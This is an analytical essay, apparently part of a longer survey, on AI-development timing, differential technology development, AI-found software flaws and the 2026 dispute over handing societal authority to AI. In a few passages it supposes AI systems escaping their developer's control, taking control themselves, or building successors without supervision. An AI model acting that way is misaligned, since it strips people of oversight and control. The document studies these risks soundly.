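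It can even be better to adopt a more productive technology more slowly. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth means a bigger disaster in every industry that can't stop using the technology. Companies that don't bear all of this damage adopt the technology too quickly.

The two models suit different dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman consider misuse that harms society without ending it, so a country can learn from the first few industries to adopt the technology. Bostrom models the launch as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone. He acknowledges that the real process may be gradual and expects his main points to still apply, but people who can start small and stop have a better option than either launching or waiting.

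### Who agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but building superintelligence would put everyone on Earth at risk. Häggström accepts that requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. If people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd and reject even 1 per cent.

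Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who should make it. He also expects that the actual decision won't come from the most legitimate process. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation but not of the comparison with surgery, because an average over the whole population hides the conflict between someone who would wait four months and someone who would wait 13 years. Seeking consent has drawbacks too, since a majority that votes for delay also decides for people who will die during it.

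Häggström also thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom disown policies that readers will take from the paper. Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that people may well quote the paper carelessly. The paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

### The people the model leaves out

Several LessWrong commenters object to starting from a person-affecting view. One argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. The same commenter asks how an elected politician would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The politician would surely call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die any sooner.

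Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than all possible future people, since they spend far more on current services than on distant problems and leave debts to their successors. A partly sympathetic commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't see extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly, but many more did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

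People who reject the impersonal view can still make this objection. Many living people want grandchildren and want humanity to continue, so a calculation of living people's interests should arguably include those wishes. Jan Kulveit, cited earlier for his work on gradual disempowerment, makes this point in the discussion.

Even modest concern for future generations makes a much longer delay worthwhile. Another commenter reran the timing model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent starting risk and 10 per cent progress, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to about 6 per cent. The 10 per cent sacrifice is the commenter's own assumption, but it doesn't seem excessive for parents.

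### Whether people would get the extra years

The model also assumes that a successful launch gives everyone a longer life. One commenter suspects that only billionaires would get it. If 3,000 people lived to 1,400 and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain across eight billion people would be less than five hours. If one person in ten got the treatment, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold in the simple model would be 77 per cent. If one person in a hundred got it, the threshold would be about 25 per cent. The same figures apply if everyone would get the treatment but it has only a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of working.

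Other commenters say the paper neglects ways to live longer without superintelligence, such as better medicine for ageing or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agrees that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but notes that very few people sign up for cryonics and that work on ageing has been slow. If doctors could soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

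A failed launch could also be worse than death, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. The main models treat failure as the end of life and count that as neither good nor bad. Including outcomes worse than death would lengthen the best delay, but nobody has a sound way to estimate by how much. Bostrom also notes that misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, which would shorten the best delay.

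### Which numbers matter most

The table starts from a 20 per cent risk, 10 per cent safety progress a year, and life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Under these assumptions, the best delay is 8 months. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Best delay | Evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk of 50% | 9.4 years | Experts' guesses, which differ enormously |
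| Safety progress of 50% a year | 2.6 years | Almost none |
| 60 years of life after success | 10.8 years | Good data on young adults' death rates, none on keeping them for life |
| 60 years of life without superintelligence | 4.0 years | Good population statistics for today's average of 40 |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | A matter of preference |
| Giving up 10% of life expectancy for future people | 11 years | A moral choice |

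Bostrom admits that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but replacing it with a million years would only shorten the delay from 8 months to about 5. It matters more whether superintelligence would give people centuries of extra life or only a couple of decades, and no experiment has settled that.

The rate of safety progress is probably the input most worth measuring. If the risk today were 10 per cent, the top of the range in the survey of AI researchers that Grace cites, waiting would help people alive now only if safety work cut the risk by more than about 20 per cent a year, and nobody has shown that it does.

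Because people don't know these numbers, Bostrom also considers a policy in which developers use test results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date. He assumes that when a capable system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Developers launch sooner after passes and keep working after failures.

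In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. The improvement is modest because the tests are so weak. Bostrom adds that they help only if the people in charge will let a failed test delay the launch.

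## Changing the direction of AI instead of its speed

People can also make AI safer by changing which technologies arrive first. Nick Bostrom proposed this in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought a technology with large commercial potential probably couldn't be stopped, and that even a single breach of a ban on the most dangerous technologies could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He wanted them to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially any that reduce the dangers of the others. Researchers now usually call this differential technology development.

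Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for people who fund and regulate research. They present it as one way to find policies, not as a replacement for other kinds of governance. The approach requires predicting what a technology will do and having some power over when it arrives, and they conclude that both are "sometimes viable".

The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people eventually invent all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in 2040 and the defence against it in 2050, and each year without the defence carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10 per cent. If extra funding brings the defence forward to 2042, the risk falls to about 2 per cent, even though the same inventions exist by 2050. Delaying the dangerous technology until 2048 would reduce the risk just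 as much, but people would wait eight years longer for its benefits. Bringing both technologies forward by five years would leave the risk at about 10 per cent, because the gap would still be ten years.

In a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the pandemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

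Scientists often object that cutting a field's funding is futile because someone else will do the work. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes Bostrom's reply that the same reasoning would make extra funding futile, yet scientists hardly ever object to extra funding on those grounds.

### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues describe three kinds of technology that reduce the risks of another. The last column gives a possible counterpart for AI.

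| Kind | What it does | Example | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Codes that lock a nuclear weapon | Methods of alignment |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Encryption that quantum computers can't break | Tools that repair software before an AI attacks it |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | A narrow system for designing drugs instead of a general one |

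Safety technologies often work badly when engineers add them late. The United States began putting electronic locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Quantum-resistant encryption is a better model for changing the direction of AI. Quantum computers, if engineers can make them powerful enough, will break most of the encryption in use today. Cryptographers saw this decades ahead and knew exactly what they had to replace, and the US standards agency published its first finished standards for the new methods in 2024. The comparison with AI is limited because few of AI's dangers are so well defined.

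### How solar power became cheap

Sandberg considers the atomic bomb and the Moon landing poor examples of speeding up a technology, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He prefers the example of solar power, which governments supported as a substitute for fossil fuels.

Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and satellites were among the first uses. Solar panels cost $1,865 per watt in 1956, $106 in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, according to Our World in Data (all in 2019 dollars). The price fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number of panels ever made doubled, as manufacturers improved their methods and standardised their products. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 per cent.

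The difficulty is getting through the early doublings. If panels cost five times too much to compete with coal, the industry needs a little over seven doublings, which means making about 150 times as many panels as it has ever made. Few ordinary customers will buy panels at that price, and a company that sold them at a loss would be paying for lessons its rivals could copy.

Governments subsidised solar power instead. In 1994 Japan began a programme that at first covered about half the cost of a home solar system. In 2000 a German law guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. The guaranteed rate for later installations fell each year, which pushed manufacturers to cut costs. Chinese companies then built enormous factories, at first largely to supply Europe. Between 2009 and 2019, the cost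 of electricity from new large solar plants fell from $359 to $40 per megawatt-hour, while electricity from new coal plants stayed at about $110.

German lawmakers steered the development of solar power by deliberately creating a market to make it cheaper. They didn't plan for Chinese companies to take over most of the manufacturing, or for several German ones to go bankrupt. The subsidies probably don't explain the whole fall in price, since research also helped, and falling prices were a cause of higher sales as well as a result.

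Drago treats renewable energy as proof that people can steer technology, and says it makes up close to half of all electricity production. That is roughly its share of the world's generating capacity, but it produces only about a third of the electricity, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025. Solar power shows that a substitute can become cheaper than what it replaces after decades of support, but much of the harm may have happened by then.

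AI would be harder to redirect in this way. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel runs a kettle as well as one from coal, whereas a narrow AI system can't do everything a general one can. Some people also expect the first country to build advanced AI to dominate the others, which nobody expected of the first country to build a large coal plant. The German subsidies ran for 20 years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

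### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants technology to advance quickly, but with people favouring technologies that make defence easier than attack. Besides the practical benefits, he argues that people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful central authority. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people to stay free.

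Buterin, a leading advocate of speeding up defence, includes in his list of defences air filters, early detection of new diseases, more secure software, and ways for internet users to correct misleading posts. These would do little against a hostile superintelligence, so in January 2025 he added a measure that people might need in an emergency, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

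*Preparing for Launch*, a 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, brings a similar approach to American policy. It argues that markets alone won't direct AI towards everything society needs, so the government and philanthropists should pay for useful projects that companies neglect. The essay introduces a collection of proposals, one of which is to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents a common type of security flaw. This would remove many flaws at once, including some that nobody has found.

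Some people would answer that nobody needs to pick defensive technologies, because faster science favours defence anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a simple model of this. Large organisations, such as governments, have the latest protective technology, while the small groups that might attack them are *T* years behind. Science advances at a rate *g* per year. A fraction *s* of new capabilities are protective and a fraction *o* are offensive. AI gives small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. The ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is then:

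*s* / (*o* × [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>])

Suppose *s* equals *o* and the lag is 10 years. Without AI's help to small groups, the ratio is 1.22 if science advances by 2 per cent a year and 1.63 if it advances by 5 per cent, because the same lag leaves attackers further behind when science advances faster. If AI closes half the gap, the ratios fall to 1.10 and 1.24. If it closes the whole gap, the ratio is 1 at any speed.

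So the argument for general speed is weakest for a technology that gives everyone expert abilities, as AI may do. The argument also assumes that large organisations are the defenders, so the ratio is no reassurance to someone who mainly fears a government with an AI army or an AI that escapes its developer's control.

### Tools that help workers

Steering can also aim at higher wages. In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that whether a government should favour innovations that raise the demand for workers depends on how well it can redistribute income. If it could move money from winners to losers at no cost, it should let companies develop whatever adds most to output and then share the proceeds. If redistribution is costly, it should also weigh each innovation's effect on wages, especially those of poorer workers.

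Here is an invented example. A company can develop a machine that replaces workers or a tool that helps them.

| | Change in total output | Change for workers | Change for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | +10 | −4 | +14 |
| Tool | +6 | +5 | +1 |

Left alone, the company will develop the machine. If redistribution costs nothing, that is also the best choice for society, because the government can take 9 from the owners and give it to the workers, leaving each group with a gain of 5. But if half the money is lost through tax avoidance, administration and discouraged investment, the government must take 18 to deliver 9, and the owners end up 4 worse off than they started. The tool would leave workers just as well off and owners better off. In this example, the machine is the better choice only if at least 69 per cent of the money reaches the workers.

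A government could correct the company's choice with taxes and subsidies. If it gives gains to workers twice the weight of gains to owners, it could tax the machine by 8 and subsidise the tool by 10. The machine would then earn the company 6 and the tool 11. In practice, officials would have to estimate the effect on wages before anyone had used either product, and a company could describe almost any product as a tool that helps workers.

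Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering becomes more worthwhile at first as technology makes labour less valuable, but beyond a certain point its benefits shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. A subsidy can't raise wages much if machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people.

Mechanize expects the economy to pass that point because it thinks full automation will outcompete any tool that only assists people. Its co-founder Matthew Barnett has guessed that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Drago, who quotes these figures, replies that tools for individuals have many more potential customers than systems for replacing staff, so developers of these tools could learn faster and cut costs, as solar manufacturers did. He wants those developers to start now, because people who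 have lost their jobs to machines can't buy the tools.

Drago is right about the urgency, but the comparison with solar power seems too hopeful. Companies that automate jobs also have a learning curve, and an AI assistant that watches someone work may collect the data its developer needs to replace them. Subsidies for such tools probably make most sense as a way to keep wages up while governments get better at redistributing income.

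In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also want to prioritize tools over AI agents that act on their own. But they think an economy devoted to growth will keep pushing developers toward agents, so they would change the economy's aims too, which would be far harder than adjusting a tax.

### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

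Software security in 2026 is a good test of whether defence can come first. On 7 April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

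The models found flaws much faster than people fixed them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports how the security company VulnCheck broke down Anthropic's public figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, including unchecked ones | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
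| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares these figures with those for 8 September. In eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more flaws as fixed. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

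The true record is better than the ledger shows. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked fixed, so the ledger probably lags behind. By the end of November, Anthropic had counted 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), which still left about seven in eight without a confirmed patch.

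AI sped up the search for software flaws, a step that attackers and defenders share. An attacker needs to find one flaw and a way to exploit it, while a defender has to check that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, release it and get users to install it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company has since passed more of this checking to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the reports he received. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were minor flaws, and nine still needed assessment.

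The value of a head start therefore depends on how much defenders can repair before it ends. Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, and Glasswing is already eight months old. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws, so the delay doesn't seem to have caused much harm so far, but nobody can count attacks that use flaws the defenders haven't noticed.

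This suggests that Anthropic's project sped up too little of the defence, but it doesn't refute differential technology development. Paying people to check reports and funding AI that writes and tests repairs would probably now protect more software than building another model that finds flaws. The plan to translate old code into Rust looks more valuable for the same reason.

### Choosing the wrong technology

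Many technologies can't be classified as either protective or dangerous. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour, partly in the hope of making them safer. The method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, which intensified the AI race. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether a technology should count as defensive only if it can't be used for anything except defence, a test very little software would pass.

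Experts also misjudge what a technology will do. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, expected it to make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Bostrom's own list of technologies worth promoting in 2002 included surveillance and superintelligence. He reasoned that superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Someone who applied the same principle today but thought superintelligence was the greatest danger would recommend slowing it down.

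Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology more reliably if its danger comes from a defining feature, or if it improves gradually. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a chemical one. A better vaccine or a more secure program is also a fairly safe choice, because it acts directly on the problem. General-purpose technologies such as AI are the hardest to judge.

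When there are many funders, a good project can still get money even if most of them fail to see its value. If ten funders each independently have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a valuable defence, the chance that at least one pays for it is about 89 per cent. A vaccine needs only one successful developer, unlike a ban, which needs nearly everyone to comply. But a dangerous project also needs only one funder who mistakes it for a safe one.

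Competition affects these choices differently. A country that pays to repair open-source software becomes safer even if no other country helps, and solar panels are now cheap enough to sell without idealistic buyers. But if a country taxes machines that replace workers, it may fall behind one that doesn't. People can therefore start speeding up many defences without waiting for an agreement, but developing a less capable substitute for general AI would probably require one.

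## Who should steer, and the dangers of steering

Any coalition strong enough to enforce an agreement on general AI would also have great power over the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who named the three conditions for steering a civilization, think such power could become permanent. They call this change the Choice Transition, after which someone who plans far ahead controls which major new forces arise. Until then, forces such as markets and arms races arise without anyone choosing them.

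*On the emergence of history's reins*, a version of the essay, places this change at the end of a long history. Physics best explains what was happening ten billion years ago, and biological evolution best explains what was happening ten million years ago. By ten thousand years ago, the spread of ideas and customs mattered too. Each force gave rise to the next by accident. Humans can plan, but so far they do it well only on the scale of a construction project or a mass vaccination campaign.

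Whoever completed the Choice Transition would have to control forces among their own supporters as well as external ones. A ruling party that suppressed every rival but didn't notice its own officials drifting towards different aims would eventually lose control.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the change would probably never be reversed, because a power that can see successors coming will allow only the ones it approves of. It could give up control voluntarily, but they consider this unlikely. Their claim that the change would last is partly true by definition, since a power that lost control to something it hadn't foreseen wouldn't count as steering well enough. It is uncertain whether anyone could ever steer that well. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think someone very likely will, though they accept that foresight might never catch up with a world that keeps getting more complex.

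The idea is neutral about who steers and what they want. An immortal dictator could steer, as could a single AI system, a dominant state or a democratic world republic. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters would also qualify if its citizens could foresee harmful new forces and agree to prevent them, even if they disagreed about nearly everything else.

### How AI could help, take over or block steering

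AI could make steering easier by improving foresight and helping rivals cooperate. Two governments might each give their secrets to an AI negotiator, let the two negotiators work out a fair bargain, and then delete the negotiators so that the secrets never leak. An AI inspector could examine a data centre closely and report only whether its owner had broken the rules.

AI could also determine who steers. A dictator today needs deputies, who may disobey, but AI might let a small group manage a whole country without them. AI systems could take control themselves, or a company could rely on them so heavily for planning that it would be hard to say whether people or machines were in charge. Voters could also agree to concentrate more power in elected leaders if AI made those leaders accountable enough.

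AI could instead leave less room for anyone to steer. A company can follow its owners' values today partly because its competitors expand slowly and employ people with consciences. Companies run by AI might have neither limitation, so competition could be much harsher.

Automated research could make all this happen quickly. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think some of the best outcomes would come from a broad coalition that completed the transition before any single group could seize control. They don't think this is feasible yet.

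### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis objected to this kind of control in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), long before anyone connected it with AI. He argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation limits the next by changing the world it inherits, and each can rebel against what it was given. But if one generation could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be subject to its power. Better machines wouldn't free them, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines.

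Lewis went on to argue that the people with this power, whom he called the Conditioners, would have given up all inherited morality. Guided only by their own impulses, they would be ruled by the nature they thought they had conquered. This argument is less convincing, since people who shape their descendants could keep the moral beliefs they grew up with. But his main point doesn't depend on it. A company that chose the values of an AI tutor used by most of the world's children would have something close to the power he feared, even if its staff were kind.

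Competition also shapes people without their consent, as the spread of farming did. But later generations may find an unplanned outcome easier to change, because nobody has to defend it. Lewis's argument is therefore strongest against steering that locks in what people will value, and much weaker against steering that keeps choices open, such as a rule that stops a government from making itself impossible to remove.

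### Hayek on what planners can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to distrust large plans: nobody can gather the knowledge such plans require. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that tin had become scarce. Most people who use tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. They see the price rise and use less. Each of them knows things about their own work that no central office could collect, and the price lets them act on that knowledge together.

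Hayek later called competition a discovery procedure, because much useful knowledge doesn't exist until people try things. Some hospitals, for example, may find uses for AI that no planner would have thought of if each experiments in its own way. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent, which is better than a planner's single attempt with a 50 per cent chance.

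This works well when failures are small and the people who take the risks also suffer the losses. If each of those ten attempts also had a 1 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk would be nearly 10 per cent. Prices barely reflect this danger, because a developer that causes a global catastrophe would suffer only a tiny part of the harm.

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that governments could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use. He objected much more to officials directing production than to general rules that apply to everyone. His argument is therefore a strong objection to a government that tries to choose the best uses of AI for the next 50 years, but a weak one to a law that makes every developer meet the same safety standard.

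Better AI might give planners more of the knowledge they lack. But the people and companies they plan for would have better AI too, and would probably behave in more complicated ways.

### A cure that could be worse

Assadi's model covers how world government, treaties or strong defences could prevent an evolutionary future. Assadi leaves open how good or bad this unchosen future would be, and warns that trying to stop it could "pose serious risks of its own".

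The gravest danger of steering is probably a lasting world tyranny. A government able to suppress harmful competition everywhere could also suppress opposition everywhere, and AI could help it stay in power. The technologies that Assadi thinks might help humanity choose its future would be just as useful to a tyrant. With indefinite life extension, a tyrant would not need a successor, and reliable lie detection would expose not only countries that cheat on treaties but also disloyal officials.

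Uncontrolled competition could also end terribly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds run the economy and lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Nobody knows how likely either outcome is. But a mistake by a world government would affect everyone at once, while separate countries can learn from each other's failures if they are survivable. This is a good reason to try narrow agreements before creating a general authority.

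### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a way to steer without deciding the destination too soon. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing before making any irreversible choice. They call this period the long reflection. It might last tens of thousands of years, according to a Global Priorities Institute definition included in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). It might delay choices such as whether to settle other star systems.

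Hanson (2021), who doubts that people can steer much at all, thinks the proposal is dangerous. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, he notes that supporters have suggested periods of reflection lasting from a few centuries to a million years. He argues that the many small choices of ordinary life add up, over a few decades, to changes that are practically impossible to reverse. Nobody decided that English should become a world language, for example, and nobody could easily undo it. A global authority that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to interfere with far more of life than one that only prevented nuclear war.

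The authority might also never give up control. Hanson expects people to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could make people worse at reasoning and hold back moral progress. New technology sometimes raises moral questions that people hadn't thought to ask. For instance, doctors had little reason to debate brain death until ventilators could keep a patient's body breathing.

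The best reply is that a period of reflection could delay a few decisions and leave everything else alone. Languages, fashions and most technologies could keep changing while countries agreed not to launch ships to other stars or give AI permanent control of their armies. Hanson accepts that people might manage this if they restricted only a small number of areas, and not for long. The Montreal Protocol restricted one group of chemicals worldwide without a world government.

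This answers the objection about a frozen society, but only part of the objection about authority. If a single ship could claim a distant galaxy, someone would have to watch everyone able to build one. MacAskill admits in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A short period of reflection that ends unless countries renew it seems much safer than one that lasts until everyone agrees.

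### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies began arguing publicly about whether humans should keep steering. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that he despised this view and that people held it because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good.

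Ball pointed out that someone who held this view five or ten years ago would probably have expected today's AI to cause much more unemployment than it has. That is some evidence against AI quickly displacing humans, but it is a weak guide to what more capable systems will do. He accepted that he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI once superintelligence exists. This person didn't want that outcome but thought it better than everyone dying.

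On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often called for human control of AI, and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

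Supporters of handing over decisions to AI compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that once these cars crash less often than human drivers, insisting on driving causes avoidable deaths. The argument is strong for cars because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still chooses where to go. But people disagree about what a government should aim for, so there may be no fact about which AI would govern best.

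Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if a more centralized system would be more efficient. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said companies may need to slow or stop in some cases, including when AI develops its own successors without enough human supervision.

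The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the reply didn't address Amodei's earlier remarks. Most of the remarks Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction fairly well. Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that AI might one day direct scientific research. But he had also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. That is close to governing, although he offered it as one possible future and said the distribution could be derived from human values. He had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

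Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably take Amodei's writing as support for a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The public record seems to support Mowshowitz on what Amodei has said he wants, but it can't show where Anthropic's work will lead.

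Anthropic's rivals have also rejected a handover of society to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover", and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Mowshowitz thinks all these companies know that people don't want a handover but have no workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not building superintelligence.

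AI could also move from performing tasks to governing without anyone deciding that it should. A finance ministry might use AI to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, and then to answer legislators' questions about it. Each of these is a task, but ministers who no longer understood the budget would have little choice but to approve it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

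### The Pope on human responsibility

Pope Leo XIV took a firmer position in a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. In the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, he said that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people have a responsibility to guide its uses, change them and sometimes refuse them. He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He gave the example of people on lists of suspects or in border-control databases, who risk being treated as mere data.

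The Pope also opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personality, because this could hide human responsibility and leave injured people to deal with a faceless entity. If an AI system wrongly stopped someone's disability payments, for instance, the officials who chose it could blame the system. He believes that AI systems have no experiences, which some philosophers would question, but his point about responsibility doesn't depend on that. The point applies less well to companies, which are already legal persons, because courts can take their money and punish their directors.

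The Pope's position conflicts most clearly with Amodei's on weapons. The Pope urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A ban that democracies and their adversaries could both verify might satisfy both men, but a promise by one side alone would not satisfy Amodei.

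The Pope thought international institutions were the most urgent need, since many of the ethical principles are already known. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes him calling for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability".

### Elections, treaties and citizens' assemblies

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to build artificial general intelligence, and that people wouldn't vote for it if they could. The polls showing large majorities for caution give this some support.

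| Method | Whom it binds | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and national laws | Everyone in one country | Voters can remove the people who decide | AI is one issue among many, and laws take years |
| Treaties | Countries that join | Rivals can hold back together | Governments that nobody freely elected also take part |
| Citizens' assemblies | Nobody, unless a government acts | Ordinary people have time to learn and discuss | Organisers choose the question and the experts |

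Elections give the clearest authority to steer AI, but they are slow. Amodei complains about the slowness of politics but accepts that there are often good reasons for it, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. American elections also leave out foreigners, who would share the danger from an American company's mistake.

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to reflect the wider population. They hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held one online about AI and the reliability of information, after fraudsters had used faked videos of famous people to advertise false investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met by video in groups of about ten.

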